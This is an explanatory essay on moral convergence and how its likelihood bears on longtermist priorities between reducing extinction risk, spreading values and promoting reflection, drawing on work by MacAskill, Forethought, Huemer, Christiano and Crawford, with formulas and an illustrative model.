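# Moral convergence and long-term priorities: survival, spreading values or promoting reflection

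## What moral convergence is and why it matters for priorities

Strong longtermism is the view that what matters most about today's most important decisions is their effect on the very long run. People who accept it, or who just want the far future to go well, can do three broad kinds of work. They can help civilisation survive by lowering the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics, war or advanced AI. They can spread values (also called moral advocacy) by persuading more people of a particular moral view, such as that animal suffering matters a great deal, in the hope that it will still shape decisions centuries from now. Or they can promote reflection, which means leaving open what the right values are and trying to give later generations the time and freedom to work it out.

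Ensuring survival, spreading values and promoting reflection compete for limited money and careers. Which does the most good depends largely on how future people will behave. If any civilisation that lasts long enough will discover what is right and act on it, the present generation needs to ensure almost nothing but survival, and campaigning for better values only brings forward changes that would have happened anyway. If a surviving civilisation will probably settle on mistaken values and keep them, ensuring survival achieves rather little, and improving those values looks like the better priority.

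Moral convergence occurs when civilisations or people with different starting points come to hold roughly the same, correct moral views. This definition does not require moral realism, the view that moral truths exist independently of anyone's attitudes. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) suggests that where a realist speaks of the correct moral view, an antirealist can think of the preferences she would have after some ideal process of reflection. Unlike a realist, an antirealist who hopes for convergence is hoping that other people's descendants will come to value what she would have valued on reflection.

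### Path dependence and random walks

*Should we expect moral convergence?* gives the fullest set of definitions. It is an unsigned, undated working document that warns that it contains very early, speculative thoughts. Its moral convergence hypothesis is that a wide variety of sufficiently good civilisations, given enough time, will end up with roughly the correct preferences. A companion hypothesis covers empirical beliefs, since a civilisation with the right aims could still fail if it had a false picture of the world. "Sufficiently good" means that the civilisation has come through the next thousand years without extinction, irrecoverable collapse or an AI dictatorship. The document acknowledges that "wide", "sufficiently" and "roughly" still need exact definitions.

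Convergence can fail through path dependence, which means that where a civilisation ends up depends predictably on where it began. In a chaotic system, the starting values might completely determine the final values without helping anyone forecast them. The author does not count this as path dependence, and for someone deciding what to do today it is no different from chance. The author distinguishes a weak version of path dependence, about civilisations in general, from a strong version, about sufficiently good ones, and lists both as ways for convergence to be false. But only the strong version clearly conflicts with convergence, because civilisations that fall under a permanent dictatorship could end up with many different values while every civilisation that avoids one arrives at the same values.

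The other alternative is a random walk, in which final values are basically random. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, compares this to two people walking from the same spot. After ten metres they are still close together, whichever directions they took, but after a hundred miles a slight difference in heading puts them very far apart. Moral reflection might be at least partly like this. If so, humanity is only about ten metres in, and people whose values are close now could end up far apart after much more reflection.

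The two kinds of failure have different consequences for strategy. Under path dependence, work on today's values is worthwhile because a shift at the start produces a predictable shift at the end. Under a random walk it does not, unless somebody also stops the walk. The possibility of a random walk makes reflection look risky, as Dwarkesh Patel suggested to MacAskill on the Dwarkesh Podcast. If moral change is a random walk and present values are unusually good by luck, a thousand more years of it may just bring regression to the mean. MacAskill replied that moral progress is not in general a random walk, because many forces act on culture and belief. A planner can also ignore random walks if random values are as likely to produce a good outcome of a given size as a bad one of the same size, since the two cancel in expectation. Many moral views lack this symmetry, however, as the working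 document points out.

Convergence in this sense is a forecast about actual civilisations, whereas an older use of the word in metaethics concerns idealised people. Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* uses "Convergence Thesis" for the claim that moral realism is false if fundamental moral disagreements exist, meaning disagreements that would persist among people who are rational, open to new evidence and fully informed of the non-moral facts. Realism could be true even if every civilisation that ever exists goes wrong morally, and all of humanity's descendants could come to agree for reasons unrelated to moral truth.

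### Agreement, accuracy and motivation

A world in which everyone holds the same moral view might still be a bad one, because the view might be wrong or nobody might act on it. Forethought's essay therefore uses a stricter standard called widespread, accurate and motivational convergence (WAM-convergence), in which most people with power come to understand what makes a future good and are significantly motivated to pursue it. The claim that this will happen is strong, because it implies that even a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about an excellent future, since he too would come to understand what is good and be motivated to pursue it. Forethought reports that a surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this.

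People can come to agree on a moral view for reasons that have nothing to do with its accuracy. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the late nineteenth century, when the United States government put it under heavy pressure to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons today disapprove of the practice. Federal pressure would have produced this agreement whether or not the new view was better. People also can't easily check for accuracy by looking at the direction of change, because they judge history by modern values, which make it seem to have moved the right way.

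People who could learn the moral truth may also lack the motivation to act on it, and the reason depends on what moral judgements are. Externalists hold that a person can sincerely believe stealing is wrong and be no less inclined to steal. If they are right, a whole society could learn the moral truth without changing its behaviour. Internalists hold that believing an act wrong brings some aversion to it. If they are right, learning the moral truth would affect what people want, which gives people a reason to avoid learning it. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, applies both points to an immortal dictator. He might learn what is morally valuable and not care. Or, if he foresees that learning it would change what he wants, he might arrange never to learn it.

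The kind of motivation also matters. Philosophers distinguish wanting to do good *de re* ("of the thing itself") from wanting to do good *de dicto* ("of what is said"). In Forethought's example, Alice helps the poor and believes that this is the best thing to do. If she would carry on even after learning that something else was better, her motivation is *de re*, because she wants to help the poor, which happens to be good. If she would switch, her motivation is at least partly *de dicto*, because she wants to do whatever is best, and she may also go looking for it. WAM-convergence requires *de dicto* motivation. People with only *de re* motivation do good only to the extent that their current causes happen to be the right ones, and a better argument will not change what they do.

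Forethought asks whether WAM-convergence would happen under "reasonably good conditions", meaning that nothing major prevents people from producing an excellent future once they want to. Apart from extinction, the main obstacle is lock-in, an event after which certain values, institutions or distributions of power become effectively permanent. The working document's phrase "sufficiently good" sets a similar condition. Planners, however, need the overall chance that convergence will happen, which is lower. If convergence had a 50% chance under good conditions, and good conditions had a 40% chance of arising, the overall chance would be 20%.

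### The 50% and one-in-a-billion cases

The unsigned document's main contribution to the question of priorities is to make the answer depend on how likely moral convergence is. If convergence is highly probable, say 50% likely, its author finds it hard to deny that the best course is to get civilisation into a good enough state (no extinction, no permanent collapse, no lock-in of values) and leave the rest to future people. If convergence is very unlikely, say one in a billion given survival, it becomes much more plausible that the best course is to improve how the future goes if humanity survives.

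If a project lowers extinction risk by one percentage point, and survival leads to the best outcome with probability one in a billion, the project adds 0.01 × 0.000000001, or one in a hundred billion, to the chance of the best outcome. (The document has "1 in 10^-11" where it should have 1 in 10^11, but this does not affect the reasoning.) If survival led to the best outcome with probability 50%, the same project would add 0.005, or one in 200, which is 500 million times as much. The author thinks it plausible that promoting a certain set of values could raise the chance of the best outcome by more than one in a hundred billion. The author also compares spending most of the available resources on extinction risk over the next hundred years with investing them until their owners control a significant share of the world's wealth and can steer humanity. If convergence is improbable enough, the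 second plan might be better even if it missed 99% of the opportunities to reduce existential risk.

The tiny chance of convergence matters less here than it seems to. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% is a relative increase of 1.25%. Raising a one-in-a-billion chance of convergence by the same proportion improves the chance of the best outcome just as much. But the chance of survival can grow by at most a quarter before it reaches certainty, while the chance of a good result given survival could in principle grow a billionfold. The rule depends on whether anyone knows how to increase the latter.

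The calculation also gives value only to the best outcome. If a future without convergence would still be worth a tenth of the best one, then raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth about 0.001 of the best future, however unlikely convergence is. That is a hundred million times the document's figure. The one-in-a-billion case is a reason against survival work only if failing to converge means losing nearly all of the best future's value.

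Although survival looks most valuable if moral views converge, convergence also makes it less important that the survivors be human. If very different beings would all arrive at the moral truth, humans are not the only ones who could reach it. In the document's examples, intelligence might evolve again from surviving vertebrates within the next billion years, aliens might settle much of the universe now within human reach, or artificial agents capable of general reasoning might take humanity's place. If convergence holds, each of these successors could be as likely as humans to reach the truth, or more likely if humanity is doing worse than a typical species would.

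### Existential impact and trajectory impact

To compare projects that affect survival with projects that affect values, one needs a common measure. *Beyond Existential Risk* supplies one. An existential catastrophe is extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. A trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the future is, given that no such catastrophe occurs. The extra expected value of an action x, over a baseline b, is then

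(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

with these meanings:

- b is the baseline action, in which one simply wastes the time or money in question.
- Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if one takes action x, and Pb is the same probability under the baseline.
- Kx is the expected value of the future under action x, given that no existential catastrophe occurs, and Kb is the same quantity under the baseline.

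If a catastrophic future has value zero, the future is worth PxKx in expectation under the action and PbKb under the baseline. Adding and subtracting PxKb lets us write the difference as (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb). MacAskill and Assadi call the first term the action's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact. The split is partly a convention for actions that improve both the odds of survival and the future that follows. Because the formula multiplies the change in K by the new probability Px, it counts the part of the gain that depends on both improvements as trajectory impact.

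The paper's example shows why the second term matters. In it, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. A world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce moral diversity and entrench authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If there is no other risk, the existential impact is 0.01Kb and the trajectory impact is −0.05Kb. Forming the world government is therefore worse overall by 0.04Kb, although a rule of minimising existential risk (Nick Bostrom's "maxipok") would recommend it.

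A simpler, related formula calculates the future's expected value by multiplying the chance of survival by the value of the future given survival. MacAskill and Trammell (2025) call it the SF model, for Surviving and Flourishing, in *The basic case for better futures*. If Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10% of the best feasible future, MacAskill calculates that removing all risk to survival would gain 2% of the best feasible future (20 points times 10%). Removing all shortfall in flourishing would gain 72% (80% times the missing 90%), or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would gain as much as eliminating the risk entirely. These figures measure how large each problem is, but MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against prioritizing flourishing is that it may be hard to make progress on.

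### An illustrative model

The SF model has no term for convergence. Adding one takes a single extra line. The version below is an illustration made up for the present discussion, with assumed numbers, and comes from none of the works named above:

Expected value = S × K, where K = cH + (1 − c)L

S is the probability that civilisation avoids extinction and comparable catastrophe. K is the value of the future given survival, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best reachable future is 1. c, the odds of convergence, is the probability, given survival, that the future converges on the correct moral view and acts on it. H is the value of a future that converges, and L is the value of one that does not. The starting values are S = 0.8, H = 1 and L = 0, so the expected value starts at 0.8c.

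Each of the three strategies raises a different term in the formula. Survival work raises S. Promoting reflection raises c, because people who have time, freedom and good arguments are more likely to find the correct view and act on it. Spreading values raises L, because if later generations never converge, what they do will depend on the values they happen to inherit, and better values make for a better future. If they do converge, they would have reached the correct view anyway and spreading values makes no difference, so L counts only in the (1 − c) share of cases.

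The table gives the gain in expected value from raising one quantity by 0.01 while the others stay at their starting values.

| Odds of convergence (c) | Survival (S) up by 0.01 | Convergence (c) up by 0.01 | Value without convergence (L) up by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.0008 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.0072 |
| One in a billion | 0.00000000001 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

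Per point gained, survival work is worth more than values spreading once c passes about 0.44, but worth more than reflection only once c passes 0.8. So if c is 50%, the size of the stakes alone does not justify the unsigned document's advice to secure survival. The advice also requires that a point of survival be considerably easier to gain than a point of convergence. Part of the disagreement is about classification, since the document's "good enough state" includes the absence of value lock-in, whereas in this model preventing lock-in raises c.

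The bottom row also needs care, because adding 0.01 to odds of one in a billion means multiplying them by ten million. If convergence is that improbable, reflection presumably has very little influence on anyone's values, and nobody knows how to achieve the 0.008 gain in the middle column. Raising L does not require anybody to converge, which is why pessimism about convergence tends to lead people towards values spreading.

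The boundary between S and K is partly a choice. If L is 0, a civilisation that survives but never converges has lost everything of value, which is itself an existential catastrophe on the definition given earlier. In *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, MacAskill complains that the term "existential risk" blurs together two different ways of affecting the future, keeping civilisation going and making it better. To keep them separate, the model counts extinction and comparable catastrophes under S and failure to converge under K.

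Multiplying S by K also assumes that the futures rescued by survival work are as good, on average, as other surviving futures. MacAskill, drawing on work by Philip Trammell, doubts this. A civilisation that came close to destroying itself is more likely to be badly coordinated or directed, so the rescued futures are probably worse than the average surviving future. If K is 0.5 on average but only 0.3 in the rescued futures, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 0.003 rather than 0.005.

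## How likely convergence is

The odds of convergence depend partly on how exact the agreement has to be. If many different futures would each be nearly as good as the best one, people could disagree a good deal about morality and still produce something excellent. In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill instead assume "no easy eutopia", meaning that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the value that civilisation could achieve. Rough agreement would then leave most of that value out of reach. They think people could still hit this target if they aimed for it, just as engineers who set out to build aeroplanes succeeded even though very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine. But anyone arguing for convergence has to identify something that would steer people's values precisely towards the correct view.

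### Agreement today

People with very different worldviews agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, and some of their remaining disputes are about facts. For example, two people might disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences. If most moral disagreement is like this, humanity could already be close to convergence.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that agreement about what to do under scarcity is good evidence that people will agree about what to do with abundance, because health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. Hedonists think that only pleasant experience makes a life go well, while preference theorists think that getting what one wants does. Both want people to be healthy, though neither values health for itself. Once everyone is healthy and rich, the two camps will turn to what they value for its own sake, and advanced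 technology will let them pursue it much further. A life engineered for maximum pleasure might be undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, and a preference theorist would see little value in that.

People may also agree only because they have hardly begun to reflect. A footnote to the Forethought essay models its comparison with two walkers mathematically. If two views drift independently and at random across a plane from a shared starting point, the expected distance between them grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart on average. But this model leaves out any pull towards a particular view. With a pull that strengthens with distance, the expected gap stops growing and settles at a level that depends on how strong the pull is. The two models give almost the same result for people who have only just started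 reflecting, so we can't tell from present agreement which model is right.

### Past moral progress

Values have also moved in a consistent direction. Forethought cites the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey, as evidence that people tend to move from "traditional" to "secular-rational" values as their societies industrialise, and from "survival" to "self-expression" values as those societies later become knowledge economies.

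The philosopher Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, uses a much longer record of liberalization to argue for moral realism. By liberalism he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. He reports that other humans caused between 10% and 30% of deaths in primitive societies. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country was a genuine democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. Every country has outlawed slavery.

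Huemer thinks that explanations which leave out moral truth can't account for this. Genes change too slowly to explain shifts such as the decline of American racism from the 1960s, which nobody attributes to racists having fewer children. Culture explains why a child today grows up opposed to slavery, but not why so many cultures came to oppose it. Separate explanations for each change, such as industrialisation for abolition, would make it a coincidence that all the changes fit one coherent outlook. Huemer instead thinks people have a weak capacity to recognise moral truths by reason, much as they recognise mathematical ones. A few people are less biased than their contemporaries and notice some of their society's errors. They argue for a position slightly closer to the truth, and they tend to win because they reason better and more often hold influential jobs. The next generation of reformers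 starts from that position. For example, John Locke defended toleration for other religions but not for atheists, and once people had accepted the first, they could more easily see the case for the second.

If this mechanism exists, it should keep working on the remaining errors, which would be a reason to expect convergence. Several critics think other causes explain the record better. In *Testing Moral Progress*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson credits rising wealth. In a passage reproduced in Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), he points out that one of the two main factors on which national values differ correlates strongly with national wealth. Nations score higher on this factor as they get richer, and a sudden jump in wealth brings a sudden jump in the score. Yet within a nation, people who score higher on it are not richer on average.

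That last finding matters because Huemer had considered wealth and rejected it, partly because the aristocrats of the past were rich and secure but thoroughly illiberal. If values depend on the wealth of the whole society, the aristocrats are not a counterexample. Huemer also objects that humans have lived in poor societies for nearly all of history, so evolution had no chance to give them a gene for liberalism in rich ones. The critic in the Slate Star Codex post, a dialogue, replies that people don't need such a gene, just as they don't need one to take an aeroplane when they are in a hurry and a bus when they want to save money.

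The same critic doubts that the countries moved independently. Important people wear ties in France, Russia, China and Nigeria, but this doesn't show that ties are objectively correct, because these countries copied one another. Britain's parliament likewise influenced India's. Forethought similarly notes that many countries abolished slavery under British pressure. Extrapolating from moral trends also gives different results depending on the starting date. Someone in 1750 who looked back over three centuries of European conquest could have inferred that colonialism was morally right.

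But Slate Star Codex suggests one way that values could still converge. Its critic thinks that people easily keep principles when they would gain nothing by breaking them. In her view, the American North could oppose slavery because its climate did not suit cotton, and people will start to respect animal rights as soon as somebody invents a good vat-grown burger. If she is right, a richer society might become more compassionate without having learned anything, and she allows that concern about harm might prevail when other things are equal. This would be a kind of convergence, but it would last only as long as compassion required little sacrifice.

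Other philosophers have also argued against the realist explanation. Hopster (2019) argues in *Explaining historical moral convergence* that the historical data fit antirealism better, and Hanno Sauer's *Moral Teleology* explains moral progress by cultural evolution and denies that realism can account for it. Hassan needs only the weaker premise that people can come to agree for reasons unconnected with rationality or truth. If they can, a realist who points to their agreement still has to show that they reached it for the right reasons.

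It isn't clear that values have converged. Convergence means that differences of opinion shrink, and Hanson sees no clear evidence that they are smaller now than thousands of years ago. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev found in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) that these differences have recently grown. According to Forethought's summary, the gap between Western countries and the rest of the world widened over about forty years, especially on "emancipative" values such as the acceptance of homosexuality, divorce, euthanasia and abortion. Countries in Europe, Oceania and the Americas increasingly endorsed these values, while endorsement in Africa and Asia stayed level or fell. Moorhouse and MacAskill caution that they have not vetted the study, and that any result of this kind depends on which values researchers choose and how they weight them. Forty years is also short compared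 with the centuries Huemer considers. But the study measures how far apart societies are, while much of Huemer's evidence concerns only the direction in which they moved.

A forecast depends on whether the cause of past progress will continue. Moorhouse and MacAskill list several possible causes that might not. Liberal values may have spread because the industrial revolution happened to begin where it did, or because they helped industrial economies grow. That second advantage could disappear once AI does the work and human labour has no economic value. Trade and the fear of war may also have encouraged conformity. There would still be reformers of the kind Huemer describes, but many past reforms also depended on victims who could protest and strike. Chickens, which humans slaughter at a rate of about 200 million a day, cannot organise, and engineers might one day design digital minds that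 never complain about servitude. Under Huemer's mechanism, an unusually perceptive reformer could speak for such victims, but this has done little for farmed animals so far. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year.

Even the amount of past progress depends on the moral view used to measure it. A total utilitarian, who wants to maximize the sum of wellbeing, might count the fall in family size as an enormous loss. Forethought estimates that the United States would now have more than a billion people if its fertility had never dropped below four children per woman, as it did in the late nineteenth century. So a utilitarian who expects, based on history, that people will converge on her view has to explain why family size moved in what she considers the wrong direction.

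### Superintelligent advice

Perhaps moral disagreement persists because humans are bad at moral philosophy. Nick Bostrom, in a passage from *Superintelligence* that Forethought quotes, compares the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. AI advisers could be better informed and less biased than any human. They could let each person simulate billions of versions of her own reflection, each lasting millions of years. They could also correct people's factual mistakes and the reasoning errors they would recognise as soon as someone pointed them out. If these two kinds of error caused all moral disagreement, good advice would end it.

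But an adviser who removes every error still has to start from somebody's values. Two people with different starting points, and different ideas of what counts as a good argument, might each reason without a mistake and end up disagreeing more. Technology could also make people less alike. Some might stay human while others upload and modify their minds, with advisers that different developers trained in different ways.

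People might also not want this advice. Politicians today pick advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is mistaken. Someone with superintelligent advisers could do the same, and forbid them to question her religion or her belief that only biological humans matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of buying your partner a birthday present. You might suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you could no longer justify favouring your partner over a stranger, and buy the present anyway. An adviser also could not always explain its conclusion to the person it advises. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to persuading a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE that online privacy is important.

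Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would find deferring to a more reflective self confusing or unattractive. They offer no survey evidence for this, and attitudes could change once people had advisers who were usually right about everything else. So superintelligent advice makes it much more likely that people could learn the correct view, if there is one, but has much less effect on whether they would ask for it.

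### Great wealth

Most people want some things for themselves and some for others. Their self-interested wants tend to be satisfied first, because a second house improves a person's life less than the first did, while a second donation may save as many lives as the first. So if people become millions of times richer, as they might in an economy run by AI, even those who are only weakly altruistic could end up spending most of their money on others.

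Forethought puts this in a formula:

U(x, y) = f(x) + y

Here x is what a person spends on herself, y is what she spends on others, and f rises ever more slowly as x grows. As an invented example, let f(x) = a × ln(x), where a is one million dollars a year. An extra dollar spent on herself is then worth a/x to her, and an extra dollar spent on others is worth 1. She spends on herself until x reaches one million dollars and gives away everything above that. With an income of two million she gives half, and with an income of a billion she gives 99.9%. If she were less altruistic, she would start giving at a higher income, but at very high incomes she would still give away almost everything.

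The conclusion depends on people's selfish desires eventually being satisfied, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think they may not be. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to own galaxies as collector's items. People also compete for status, and might want more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival has. If an extra dollar spent on such things is always worth more to someone than a dollar given away, she will never give anything, however rich she becomes. Advanced technology would also give people more selfish things to buy.

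As a rough test, Forethought compares what billionaires give with what they earn. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. Forethought derives the giving figure in the essay's notes from the estimated $190 billion that people with more than $30 million in assets gave in 2022. Billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, so if giving was proportional to wealth across the group, they gave between $40 billion and $50 billion.

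The 6% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because billionaires reinvest most of their income and might still give that money away later. Forethought guesses that between 20% and 50% of what they spend goes to philanthropy. Still, if giving began at a million dollars, the simple formula would predict that billionaires give away nearly everything beyond what they can use themselves, and they are not doing that.

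People may also give to the wrong causes. Someone could have an insatiable desire to spread their religion or build shrines to themselves. As people grow wealthier, the preferences that are slowest to be satisfied gain influence, whether or not they are correct. In the model, greater wealth might make people more likely to act on the correct view if they hold it, but this doesn't establish whether they hold it.

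### Selection for patience

Values could also spread without anyone changing their mind, if the people who hold them accumulate more wealth or have more descendants. In "Why might the future be good?" (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that natural selection favours patience. Patient investors end up owning more. People who care about the distant future may have more children to influence it, and may use their political power for long-term ends. He thought this selection has not dominated history so far because humans pass on their values unreliably. For example, a founder's children and employees bring values of their own. If a generation could choose its successors' values directly, as the designers of machine intelligences might, selection would act on the values themselves, and those who cared most about the future would come to control it.

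Christiano then expected these long-term values to be fairly benign. He guessed that a future shaped by humanity's long-term interests, with successful bargaining, would be perhaps ten times worse than his own ideal, and probably not a thousand times worse. On the scale used here, a factor of ten would make K, the value given survival, about 0.1. This is much more optimistic than one in a billion, but it still leaves nine tenths of the possible value unrealised.

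Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, tests the argument with the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to follow the shares of competing types in a population:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

In this equation xᵢ is the share of the population in group i, fᵢ is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the population's average rate. A group's share grows if it spreads faster than average. Crawford begins with two groups: aligned longtermists, who care about the far future and roughly share Christiano's values, and shorttermists, who do not care about the far future. If the aligned group always spreads faster, its share approaches 100%, however small it was at the start.

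Aligned longtermists who start at 1% of the population and spread 50% faster than everyone else would reach about 10% after five years and 60% after ten, if the advantage applies each year. Crawford says that with an advantage of only 10% they would reach 5% within seven years, but his equation gives about seventeen.

The result changes when he adds fanatics, who also care about the far future but want something terrible from it. In his example, 1% of people are aligned longtermists, who spread at a rate of 1.5, and 0.2% are fanatics, who spread at 1.8. Everyone else spreads at 1. The aligned group grows to just over 20% of the population and then shrinks, because the fanatics have become numerous enough to raise the average rate above 1.5. Running the equation to the twentieth step brings aligned longtermists back to about 1%, with nearly everyone else a fanatic. In the long run, the fastest-spreading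 group takes over regardless of the starting shares.

Crawford concedes that no fanatical group is likely to keep its lead for ever. He gives another example in which ten fanatical groups take turns at spreading fastest, each with a rate of 2 when its turn comes and 0.8 otherwise. The aligned longtermists stay at 1.5, so some fanatical group is always spreading faster than they are, but they still win because each fanatical group averages only 0.92. The outcome therefore depends on which values spread fastest on average over very long periods, and Crawford sees no principled way to estimate that. Impartial concern for others may appeal more in peaceful and prosperous times, while fanaticism spreads well among people who are frightened or looking for an identity.

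He also doubts that patience brings influence. People who care about the far future have more reason to hesitate before taking drastic, irreversible action, since they worry about unintended effects and being wrong. A ruler with no interest in the next century can transform it while pursuing his own ends. Forethought adds that selection might not have time to work if people settle the most important decisions early. Patience can also serve selfish goals, if someone cares about her own welfare in a million years as much as her welfare today.

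Selection rewards patience and rapid growth, so it would take some further reason for the values it favours to be accurate too. None of this shows that selection favours bad values.

### If moral realism is true

The arguments so far concern forces that might change people's values, and leave open whether there is a single set of values for people to converge on. Moorhouse and MacAskill address that question in their main argument against WAM-convergence. If moral realism is true, people may discover the moral truth but are less likely to be motivated by it. If realism is false, people are unlikely to arrive at the same moral views, though they may be motivated by the views they do reach.

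Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence is more likely if realism is true, because there would be moral truths for everyone to discover, and the arguments for them might be better than the arguments against them. But if these truths hold independently of anyone's attitudes, they need not be close to what humans want, and most people might find the correct view alien.

People might avoid learning such a truth if internalists are right, or learn it and ignore it if externalists are right. Moorhouse and MacAskill see everyday versions of both in attitudes to charity. Many people are reluctant to hear a lecture about their duty to give, and someone may agree that she ought to give more but still not do it.

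The unsigned working document *Should we expect moral convergence?* argues more bluntly that human values depend heavily on the fact that apes developed higher intelligence, rather than bees, lobsters or tigers. Among all the preferences a mind could have, those of bees and humans are probably close together, so it would be remarkable luck if human preferences were close enough to the truth for people to reach it. The author sees no reason to expect convergence if externalism is true, because nothing would then draw people towards the true view.

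This is too quick in both cases. Externalists deny that moral belief *necessarily* motivates people, but many people could still have an ordinary desire to do what is right. They might even acquire that desire while reflecting, as Forethought's notes acknowledge. The appeal to luck assumes that people's starting preferences determine where they end up. But beings with very different brains can all learn that there is no largest prime number. The author grants that if moral truths attracted rational minds as strongly as mathematical truths do, everyone might end up in the same place wherever they started. Under realism, convergence therefore depends mainly on how strong this attraction is and whether it affects people's motives as well as their beliefs.

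### If moral realism is false

Moorhouse and MacAskill concentrate on subjectivism, the view that what is good depends on the attitudes of the person judging. On the simplest version, one outcome is better than another if and only if you prefer it. People prefer different things, and each person cares more about avoiding their own starvation than a stranger's, so a future society could not converge on everybody's present preferences.

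More sophisticated subjectivists appeal to what a person would prefer after some ideal process of reflection. If there were one objectively correct way to reflect, everyone might then agree. But people usually become subjectivists because they are suspicious of objective moral correctness, and an objectively correct way of reflecting would be just as mysterious. If each person instead reflects in the way she prefers, she has to settle so many questions for herself, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call "free parameters", that agreement seems unlikely.

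Suppose two people reflect for a long time and both become classical utilitarians, who think the best world is the one with the greatest total of pleasure minus suffering. They would agree far more than most moral philosophers do, but they would still have to decide what pleasure is. Derek Parfit observed that the pleasures of quenching an intense thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. The two utilitarians would also have to decide which kinds of brain or computer produce pleasure most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including many that no human has ever had. If no fact about the experiences settles this, they have no reason to choose the same ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the vast majority of experiences produce less than half as much value as the very best would from the same resources. So if one utilitarian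 filled the universe with the experiences she thought best, the other could think that most of the possible value had been lost.

People who are not utilitarians must also decide what matters besides wellbeing, how to weigh different goods against each other, and whether additional amounts of a good count for less. People can reflect in different ways, too. Some give more weight to their intuitions and others to simple theories, and they differ over how far they would let an argument move them from their current beliefs.

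Suppose there are ten such questions, agreement on all of them is necessary, and two people have an 80% chance of agreeing on each. If agreement on each question is independent of agreement on the others, their chance of agreeing on all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. At 50% for each question, it is about 0.1%. These numbers are invented, and assuming independence favours pessimism about convergence, because a single cause could make people agree on several questions.

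The argument also depends on the target being narrow. Even after long reflection, someone might judge that things have gone about as well as they could if her family and friends live good lives and the rest of the future isn't terrible. Forethought acknowledges in its notes that convergence would be unnecessary for her, since many different societies could give her what she wants.

Other subjectivists reply that after reflection they would care about other people getting what *they* want, which would bring everyone's values closer together. Forethought compares this prediction to a six-year-old's certainty that she and her classmate will be best friends forever. The person who exists after reflection might have very little in common with the person making the prediction.

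### Reasons to expect a common destination

Some people are considerably more optimistic. They think that more than a tiny fraction of all possible minds would want roughly the same things after ideal reflection, and that these are the things we would end up thinking good. This convergent morality thesis is a prediction about what minds would want, so a moral antirealist can accept it.

The main evidence for moral convergence comes from people's experience of moral reflection. When people reflect, they reach conclusions they could have defended to their earlier selves. They move towards the opinions of clever people who have thought hard about a subject more often than away from them. And when they imagine handing control of the universe to someone else, they may care less about her current opinions than about whether she would make a serious effort to find out what is right. This suggests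 that reflection leads in a particular direction, at least among similar people. It does not show that they would end up close enough together to hit a narrow target, and conformity could produce some of the same effects.

One proponent gives the thesis a probability of about 75%, but warns that the figure is not robust. The same proponent estimates a 40% chance that reflection leaves individual humans with significantly different values, a 15% chance that many humans converge on something peculiar to humans, and a 45% chance that they converge on something that at least some aliens would reach too. The 75% is higher than the 45% because it also includes cases where distant minds reach a shared aim by bargaining. Convergence peculiar to humans gets the lowest figure because it requires human minds to be close to one another in some special way. Moorhouse and MacAskill also find it implausible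 that humans would converge while aliens and AIs did not. They think shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to the same narrow target, so something about the world itself would have to cause the convergence, and that might affect other minds as well.

Philosophers who tie value to idealised attitudes disagree about whether idealised people would want the same things. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem*, holds that claims about what people have reason to do can be true only if fully rational creatures would converge in their desires. He has some confidence that they would, partly because moral argument has tended to produce agreement in the past. David Sobel, in *From Valuing to Value*, thinks convergence is unlikely but still accepts that value depends on idealised attitudes. Hassan objects to Smith's inference from history because people may have agreed for reasons that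 would not influence fully rational creatures. Even if Smith is right, the people who hold power in the future may be neither fully rational nor fully informed.

Convergence is easier to get if it is part of the definition of morality. Another commenter mentions the naturalist Peter Railton, for whom, on a reading the commenter admits is simplified, moral truths are just the practices on which societies non-randomly converge. This makes such agreement correct by definition. But the societies that converged in the past were made up of people with roughly equal abilities, which may not be true of the far future. The definition also has the odd implication that people could make an action right by getting everyone to converge on it.

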